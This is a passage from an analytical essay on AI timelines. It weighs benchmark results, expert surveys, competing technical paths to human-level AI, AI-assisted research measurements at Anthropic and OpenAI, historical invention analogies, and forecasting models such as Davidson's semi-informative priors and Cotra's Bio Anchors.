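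Tests closer to paid work also give lower scores. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of realistic tasks from 11 fields with an eight-hour limit per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters that block some cybersecurity and biology work lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. The start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have some incentive to show what models can't yet do. A low first score has also been a poor predictor of the next year's score, as Humanity's Last Exam showed. Still, 12% is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system with a 16-hour horizon can do most two-day jobs.

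In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI completes for these staff are far shorter than benchmark horizons imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months, and staff choose which tasks to hand over, which may affect the average. But Naam is right that tests with automatic marking favour tidy tasks, which would make benchmark horizons overstate the length of ordinary tasks that AI can complete.

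Critics have also long expected a shortage of data. NDTV reports that Elon Musk said developers had used up the sum of human knowledge for training during 2024. It also quotes the AI specialist Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who worries that machine-written text is diluting the supply of human writing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would instead exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage, mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer, because a model produces new training material whenever it attempts a problem.

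Marcus argues that scaling was already fading in 2025, citing two disappointing models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. R&D World quotes him telling an audience at the Royal Society that scaling laws are only empirical observations, "like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out". He is right that nothing guarantees the trend will continue, but the slowdown he saw in GPT-5 didn't last. The best score on Epoch's index rose by another 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra.

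It is less clear how much of this rise scaling explains. Companies changed their training methods and harnesses while adding computing power, so supporters of scaling and critics who want new ideas can both claim part of the credit. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the company's recent acceleration.

### Altman's claim and the AAAI survey

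In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce (quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence*). Two months later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that seemed to contradict him, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

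The two statements disagree less than they appear to, because Altman did not say that scaling alone would be enough. TIME connects his claim with OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is less demanding than matching people at everything. He published no list of steps, so outsiders had to take his claim on trust.

The AAAI question was about scaling alone and mentioned no date. Someone who expected human-level AI within five years, after one more invention, should have answered "unlikely", and so should someone who expected it to take fifty years and a completely new theory. The question covered every current approach, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models.

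The number of people who answered the question that produced the 76% is also uncertain. AAAI (2025) received replies from 475 people, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Those who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger views than the rest.

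AI has advanced a great deal since then, through methods that the respondents may or may not have counted as scaling. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as companies were beginning to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. That method uses the same kind of network and much more computing power, but it also changes what the network learns from. The later test scores therefore make the respondents' doubts look weaker but don't directly refute them. Altman's claim is also unproven, since no one has a system that clearly meets OpenAI's own definition.

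### Present systems plus a few discoveries

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants to scale present systems as far as possible but thinks one or two further breakthroughs may be necessary. He has named long-term planning, better memory and the ability to keep learning among the missing pieces, yet he still expects AGI by about 2030. According to The Decoder's summary, the AAAI panel identified similar shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events, as well as in causal reasoning.

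Continual learning means that a model keeps learning from experience while it is in use. A new employee may be of little use in her first week but very valuable after six months, because she has learned how the firm works. A language model's parameters stay fixed during use, so it can only rely on notes. Developers could keep adjusting the parameters as the model gains experience, but networks trained this way tend to lose older skills as they acquire new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning would therefore require a way to store the right lessons without damaging what the model already knows.

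Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this was one of several reasons AI agents could not yet replace an employee. He also stressed reliability, having concluded from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla that each extra "nine", such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. A convincing demonstration may therefore come early in the effort.

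Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the same interviewer a month later that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second and then, when someone points out the second, brings back the first. He compared the model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will beat one who has practised for 100, though the one who practised less may well have the better career. He said he had ideas for fixing the problem but declined to explain them, so outsiders can't assess the crucial step of his path.

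Better software around the model may supply some of the missing abilities, as it did when a new harness let GPT-5.6 Sol remember more of each puzzle game. But remembering one game is much easier than turning months of experience into skill. Hassabis, Karpathy and Sutskever largely agree on which abilities current systems lack, but none has published a method that supplies them all.

### A different architecture

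LeCun thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary of his view, these models lack sensory grounding, the ability to plan, and a world model (an internal representation that predicts how the world will respond to an action).

In lectures in 2023 he added a mathematical argument. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake with each word, and the mistakes are independent, then an n-word answer is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With one fatal mistake per thousand words, a 1,000-word answer would be right only 37% of the time. The formula is correct, but the assumption that every mistake is fatal is doubtful, because models now often notice their errors and go back. The growth in time horizons would be hard to explain if models couldn't do this.

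LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. The network learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts an abstract summary of each hidden part rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. The system then uses the resulting world model to estimate what different actions would lead to, and picks the sequence that seems likely to end nearest its goal. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained a network of this kind on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects.

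That is a real result, though a long way from human-level AI. The missing step, as LeCun acknowledged in 2022, is planning at many levels at once. A person traveling from New York to Paris has to break the trip into stages, such as getting to the airport, and eventually into leg movements. Nobody has shown how a machine could learn all these levels for itself.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models get their knowledge by learning to predict what people would write. He wants an agent that has goals, acts, sees what happens and keeps adjusting to it, without a separate training phase. His criticism is mostly consistent with his essay "The Bitter Lesson", although R&D World describes it as a reversal. The essay argued that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. Imitating human writing is a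 way of building in human knowledge, and the supply of such writing is limited.

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows what learning from experience can achieve. It became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But a game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can lose a million times without harm. Most human work has none of these features. Sutton's design also depends on networks that learn continually without forgetting, the same unsolved problem that Karpathy and Hassabis describe.

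AAAI's chapter on embodied AI supports part of Sutton's and LeCun's case by arguing that a system cannot learn how to act just by reading text or watching video. But it concedes that a system does not strictly need a body to learn about cause and effect, and it finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to embodied systems that match people.

Neurosymbolic designs combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older method of working with explicit facts and logical rules. Jones reports in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that most AAAI members thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary. In the survey, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning. That 61.8% was only about 160 people, based on how many took the reasoning questions, and it is unclear what "half" of a system's techniques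 means.

Marcus argues for such hybrids because, he says, the mind has different parts that work in different ways, whereas language models rely on one method for everything. His favourite example is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. It is superb and extremely specialised. That supports his claim that specialised design works, but it is weak evidence that such designs lead to general intelligence. AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, is a clearer hybrid. Its language model suggests new points and lines for a geometry problem, and a symbolic program works out everything that follows from them.

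Anthropic's Riemann proof also used both methods, since a model wrote the steps and a symbolic program checked them. This vindicates Marcus if a language model that uses a proof checker counts as a hybrid, but not if it counts as just a language model with a tool. The division of labor works best when someone has already written the subject in precise symbols. It is still unclear how a system should build its own symbols for a family quarrel or a business negotiation.

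Even good arguments against language models don't show that any of the proposed replacements will work, and none has yet matched language models' range. The doubts also predate GPT-3. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected them in 2019.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is unusual because it does not require a theory of intelligence. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. If each step worked, the result should think much as the original brain did.

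Scanning has progressed furthest. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, and in 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

The brain's size may be a lesser problem than turning a scan into a working model. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but much less about how strongly they affect each other, how chemicals change their behaviour, or how the connections change as the animal learns. Models built from the fly's wiring have correctly predicted which neurons take part in some simple behaviours, such as feeding. But for decades after biologists mapped the worm's wiring, nobody could reproduce its full behaviour in a simulation. This step therefore remains uncertain, and nobody knows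 how much detail it requires. Few people who expect human-level AI soon expect it to come from this path.

### Letting AI do the research

If AI systems became good enough at AI research, people would not need to know the later steps on any of these paths. The systems would build better systems, which would do better research, and so on. Sarma and colleagues attribute this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects models that are good at coding and research to produce the next generation of models.

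For the process to accelerate by itself, research has to speed up faster than it gets harder. Suppose one improvement doubles the speed of research, but the next takes three times as much work. It will then take one and a half times as long to arrive, and progress will slow. If the next improvement takes only one and a half times as much work, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish measurements of their own progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the system's priorities,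 and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is a fully automated researcher.

Neither measurement shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier rate on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

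The two findings need not conflict, because METR included unreleased models and later data, and the low end of its range is far below a doubling. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces a rise in the estimates from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop just described). He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the three numbers are not successive measurements of an accelerating process.

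The evidence also has serious gaps. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR conceded that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. It also conceded that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

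If a company's current path stops short of human-level AI, doubling its speed won't get it there, and present systems may be unable to invent the architecture they lack. METR's researchers were told that AI at Anthropic still works mainly as an assistant, and tests of independent research suggest why. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. METR similarly found that no model designed a useful evaluation.

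Two papers are a tiny sample, and the ability to choose a good research question could improve with the next generation of models, as other skills have. METR has begun to test both kinds of ability together. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. AI systems also might not need much insight. Researchers often find better designs by trying many variants, and a system that runs thousands of experiments could find one that nobody had thought of. That works only if a quick experiment can reveal a good idea. If the missing idea looks worthless until someone has spent a year developing it, the systems will need judgement that they have so far lacked, or people will have to supply it.

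## What follows if nobody can describe the whole path?

Every proposed path to human-level AI has at least one step that nobody knows how to take. That doesn't necessarily mean the goal is far off, because in some famous cases inventors worked out how to build a thing only a year or two before they built it. Many people conclude that it does, which would follow if inventors usually knew how long before.

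### Flight and the chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that nobody can predict years in advance when a new technology will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons but not when they would arrive. He writes that two years before each one, people were saying it would take fifty years.

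One of those people was Wilbur Wright. In 1901, after his and his brother Orville's latest glider produced far less lift than published tables indicated, he told Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and made better tables of their own. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur could hardly have known in the summer of 1901 that a few months' work would solve the lift problem. The story comes from Wilbur himself, who told it to French aviators in 1908 to explain why he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, but he had no obvious motive to invent one that made him look foolish.

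Enrico Fermi's doubt about nuclear chain reactions is a weaker example of blindness than people make it. In such a reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Yudkowsky has described Fermi as 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi's own team achieved one in Chicago. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. In Szilard's account, Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Things with a 10% chance happen fairly often, and Fermi was soon testing the question in his laboratory.

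Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the best-known dismissal of atomic power. According to the Times report reproduced by Today in Science History, he told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Newspapers abroad reported a stronger claim. In the agency report printed in the Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), Rutherford said that experiments "had proved" such hopes to be moonshine. In the Times version, he also said that physicists hoped to get some idea in the next few years of what atoms were and how they were made, so he was not claiming to have settled the matter. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, which consume far more energy than they release. He was right about that method but wrong to extend the verdict to every other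 one.

Szilard, then a refugee in London, was irritated by the report. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work and spent years on the wrong candidates. It was only in December 1938 that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits. So for five years Szilard couldn't describe the whole path either, even though he believed a chain reaction was possible. Less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, the United States dropped two atomic bombs.

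Most people learned that there was a path to an atomic bomb when they heard about Hiroshima, because physicists had stopped publishing their uranium results in 1940. The timing of a technology depends on how much the best-informed group knows. People judging AI from outside the companies also know less than that group, though the gap is smaller, because the companies test models for months before releasing them.

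### Fusion, and how people choose their examples

Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that has taken much longer than predicted. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. That year the engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to yield more energy than it consumes. Physicists therefore had a much clearer description of their target than AI researchers have of theirs. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of fuel that it had hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion power station sells electricity yet.

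Either list could be extended, with more dismissals that events soon refuted to show that experts are blind, or with flying cars and cities on the Moon to show that they are gullible. In both cases the examples are chosen by their outcome. Nobody tells anecdotes about a physicist who correctly said in 1933 that some now-forgotten device would never work. A fair test would start from a list of technologies that nobody knew how to build at some date, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many arrived within five, ten or fifty years.

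Without such a count, we have only anecdotes, which bear on how often experts lack a path to a technology that is near. For AI, we need to know how often a technology is near when experts lack a path to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts can't describe the path to 60% of the technologies that are less than five years off, and to 90% of those that are further away. Someone who began at even odds between near and far, and then learned that nobody could describe the path, should raise the probability of far from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5), which is a real but small shift. The Wright brothers' case shows that experts sometimes can't describe the path to a near technology, but not how much less often this happens than with distant ones.

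Yudkowsky's conclusion is compatible with this, because he argues against confident dates of any kind and notes that people have also announced inventions decades too early. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the habit of hearing that a forecast is uncertain and carrying on as if nothing will happen. Not knowing the path makes both early and late dates harder to rule out.

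### Adding up the paths

Having several possible paths may make up for not knowing which one will work. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that several paths should make us more confident that people will eventually reach superintelligence, because if one is blocked, the others remain open.

The size of the increase depends on whether the paths fail for the same reasons. Suppose four paths have chances of 30%, 20%, 15% and 5% of succeeding by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. But if the three weaker paths can succeed only if the strongest one does, the chance of at least one success stays at 30%.

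The truth probably lies in between. A single obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, could block all four paths. If that obstacle has a 50% chance of existing, the paths must have chances of 60%, 40%, 30% and 10% without it to keep their original overall figures. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 85% without the obstacle and 42% overall.

The proposed paths to human-level AI share obstacles. Sutton's path and Hassabis's both depend on continual learning. Automated research begins with present systems, so an early stall in scaling would set it back. Nearly every path needs the same chips and would be affected by the same war or ban. Brain emulation is the most independent, but few people expect it soon.

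Dependence between paths can also raise the total above 55%. Money and talent now go overwhelmingly to language models, and if these hit a limit, some of both would move to the alternatives and could improve their chances.

Splitting a path into variants can also inflate the estimate. Someone who divides the 20% path into four variants, gives each 20% and treats them as independent will get 59% from that path alone. Bostrom's claim is right in direction, because another path can't make success less likely unless it takes resources from a better one. How much another path adds depends on the obstacles it shares with the others, and people mostly don't know enough about those.

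### Multiplying the steps

A list of requirements has the opposite effect from a list of paths, because each new item lowers the total. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (Ted Sanders) broke the arrival of transformative AGI into ten requirements. They gave each a probability on the assumption that the world had already met the earlier ones, and multiplied:

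| Requirement, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the effort | 70% |
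| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Much of this result comes from the authors' definition of AGI, which requires a system to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and explicitly excludes an expensive superhuman system. For an expensive system confined to a computer, one could drop the requirements on cost, robots and mass production. The probabilities for the remaining seven requirements multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times the original figure, though the authors might well revise them for such a different target.

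The usual reply is that people who estimate a long chain of conditional probabilities set them too low. Yudkowsky calls this the Multiple Stage Fallacy, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) he argues that Joe Carlsmith committed it when estimating the risk from power-seeking AI, also by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. If the right probability for each of ten steps is 95%, the product is 60%. A forecaster who puts each step at 80% gets 11%, less than a fifth of the right answer, although no single estimate looks unreasonable.

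Caution of this kind is to be expected, because estimating the fifth step properly requires imagining a world where four unusual things have already happened, and most people instead judge it by the world they know. If researchers had already invented the algorithms and made them learn quickly, investors would invest heavily in chips and power stations, and capable AI systems would help design both. The fifth step would then be much more likely than it looks today.

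Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to account for how the steps affect one another, so it is unfair to accuse them of treating the steps as independent. They write that a world on course for transformative AGI would have far cheaper chips than they otherwise expect, but also higher risks of disruption by regulation and war. The help from AI is also limited, because the factories needed to train a system must be built before it exists, so only its less capable predecessors can help build them. It is unclear whether the adjustments were large enough, and the final estimate is so sensitive to them that it depends on their size.

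Two of the steps may also overlap. An algorithm that learns too slowly to be useful could be a failure of either one, and someone who considers both steps while estimating each probability counts that failure twice. The last five steps, all about avoiding disasters and delays, cut the total to 38% of what it would otherwise be. That seems a large reduction over twenty years, since a depression or a pandemic may delay research by a year or two without preventing it.

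Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that the product is much lower than their own intuitive estimate, but they accept the product. When a calculation from ten guessed inputs gives a result this far from their direct judgement, it would be at least as reasonable to question the guesses.

### Counting failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for a way to forecast AGI without listing the paths or steps to it. He asked what someone would believe if they knew only when people began trying to build AGI, how hard they had tried and that they hadn't yet succeeded. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) presents the method as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or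 fails.

In the simplest version each year is a trial, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Let f be the chance of success that one would have given to the first year, and n the number of failed years so far. The chance of success in the next year is then

1 ÷ (1/f + n).

Each failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance falls slowly. With f = 1/300 and n = 70, it is 1/370, or about 0.27%. The chance of failure in all of the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. This cancels to 369/379, which leaves a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of at least one success.

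The formula extends a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which amounts to setting f at one half. Under Laplace's rule, AGI would have a 12% chance of arriving in the next decade, but it would also have had an even chance of arriving within a year of the Dartmouth workshop. Davidson set f much lower by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals, such as transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures, though these comparisons are loose. If f were 1/100, the chance for the next decade would be 5.6%, and if it were 1/1,000, the chance would be 0.9%.

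Seventy years of failure lower the estimate only slightly. With f = 1/300, the chance of success within ten years would have been 3.2% at the start, before any failures, and is 2.6% now. If success was always unlikely in any given year, a long run of failures is about what one would expect, and it provides little evidence about the next year. People who cite the field's long history as evidence that AGI is remote therefore have a weak argument, unless they think the early researchers had a good chance of success.

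Calendar years are an odd unit, though, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. A simplified calculation can count research instead, dividing all AI research since 1956 into 70 equal portions and treating each as a trial, with the same f of 1/300. If researchers do as much work over the next ten years as in the field's whole history, the decade contains 70 trials instead of ten, and the chance of success rises from 10/379 to 70/439, or 16%.

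That version assumes that a given amount of research is worth as much today as it was in 1960, when the easy discoveries were still available. Davidson allowed for this by defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, so that each trial takes more work than the last. With this definition, the estimate goes up only if research is growing faster than it used to. He also defined trials as 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. If that computing power grows fourfold a year, a single year contains about 139 trials, so the chance assigned to the first trial has to be much smaller. Combining the different ways of counting, Davidson arrived at about 8% by 2036, with plausible choices giving anything from 1% to 18%.

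The method's weakness is that it ignores nearly everything people know about AI. It would give the same forecast for a field that had produced nothing since 1956 as for a field whose programs prove famous theorems, if both had used the same number of researchers and computers. Davidson meant it as a starting point, to be revised using other evidence. As a starting point, it is mostly useful against extreme confidence, since it is hard to get a probability near zero without assuming that AGI was close to impossible from the outset.

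### From the brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used one more piece of information, the existence of the human brain. Her draft report of 2020, widely known as "Bio Anchors", forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. She asked when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train such a system with the methods of 2020, even if they had no better idea than to train a very large network. The calculation, as Epoch AI lays it out in a visual guide, runs as follows:

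1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would match the brain's processing.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take in total to train a system with that much processing power.
3. Reduce this requirement over time as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
4. Project how much computation a dollar will buy. She assumed that the price would halve about every two and a half years.
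5. Project how much developers will spend on one training run. From 2025 she let this double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output.
6. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable computation exceeds the required computation.

The second step is the hard one, since no one knows how to say how much computation "trained" the brain. Cotra used six answers, her anchors, and gave each a weight:

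| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
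| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All processing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the largest single weight, 30%, to the medium-horizon network and left 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once. One that learns to run a company might get it only after months, and so would need far more computation to learn as much.

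Cotra combined the anchors with the trends and got a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

Rough arithmetic shows where that date comes from. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 11 powers of ten higher. Cotra's three trends multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year, which would close that gap in 28 years, in 2048. An error of one power of ten in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years, but an error in the growth rate moves it much more because it compounds every year.

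### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued partly through an imaginary conversation, set in 1988, with Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had compared AI with flight. Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around that time. Supercomputers reached that speed on schedule, but human-level AI did not follow because nobody knew what program to run on them.

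In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says that when AGI arrives depends on three things: the growth of computing power, which people can plot on a graph; the growth of knowledge about how to build minds, which is much harder to measure; and how much computing power it takes to build AGI with any given amount of knowledge. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third, and that gap is enough to ruin the forecast however good the graph is.

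He also thinks the brain is a bad guide to the relation. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and compensate by working in huge numbers at once, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps a second in sequence. Some tasks that need a huge network of slow parts might therefore need very little computation on fast ones. The first real AGI might use computation in a way that Cotra's quantities don't describe, and it might not be entirely a neural network.

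In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky reads Cotra's biological anchors method as a way to bound the date of the first AGI, not to pinpoint that date or identify the design. Cotra's path relies on brute force and assumes little cleverness. By the time developers can afford it, somebody will have either taken it or found a cheaper one. An unforeseen design would then bring the date forward, and 2050 would be a soft upper limit on the median.

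This answers the point about unknown designs. It also makes better use of Bostrom's many paths than adding up their probabilities, because it needs only one path to work. But that path does have to work, and Yudkowsky doubted it would. He guessed that GPT-3's design, trained in the same way on a far larger scale, would level off at roughly what GPT-4 would be able to do. He called the claim that something close to this design would suffice tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky judged a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true". The argument depends on this question, and neither man could settle it from what he knew about brains. For someone who gives the brute-force path only an even chance of ever working, Cotra's 47% before 2050 becomes a minimum of about 24%.

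Cotra herself read the result as something between a bound and a prediction. She expected the calculation to overstate the chances in the first few years, when a lack of data or slow regulation could hold up a project that had the computing power, and to understate them late in the century, when people would probably have found another path. On balance, she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Readers who quoted 2050 as the expected date were following her, but Karnofsky's argument supports the date only as a bound.

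### How the two forecasts have fared

Davidson's 8% forecast covers the period to 2036, so nobody can score it yet. Even in 2036 the outcome will hardly test it, since an 8% probability is consistent with the event happening or not. In 2023 Davidson moved to a more detailed model, which extended Cotra's calculation to include AI systems that speed up AI research. According to Alexander, this brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

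People can check more of Cotra's forecast because she predicted inputs as well as a date. Alexander reports that John Crox compared those inputs with data from Epoch AI in 2025. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency had tripled each year. Together with the growth in hardware, this had increased the effective computation available for training 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the 11 powers of ten in the rough calculation above would take just under 11 years, which moves the date from 2048 to 2031.

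Cotra had based the 30% mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. That alone would imply growth of 68% a year. She lowered the figure because she reasoned that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test with a clear score than they would on a transformative system. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

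When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander thinks this suggests that the approach was sound and that one bad input caused the error. He also cites Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, who had complained in advance that Cotra used fixed numbers for such inputs when she should have used ranges. With a range for algorithmic progress, her model would have given a probability of more than 8% for arrival before 2030.

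Alexander goes further and says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He is comparing that date with what forecasters now believe, and human-level AI has not yet arrived to confirm their forecasts. Cotra's growth rate has proved wrong, but her date has not yet, and it is close to the median of 2047 that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

The requirement itself, which was Yudkowsky's real target, seems no better supported than before. Cotra had assumed that a machine would be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, and had supported this by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passes on an observation by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier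 or later, whatever the state of machine learning. They can therefore hardly reflect how much people knew about building minds in 2020. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a defender of the method calls it the worst way of predicting timelines except for all the others, and admits that the evidence for a constant gap between natural and artificial devices is small and fragile.

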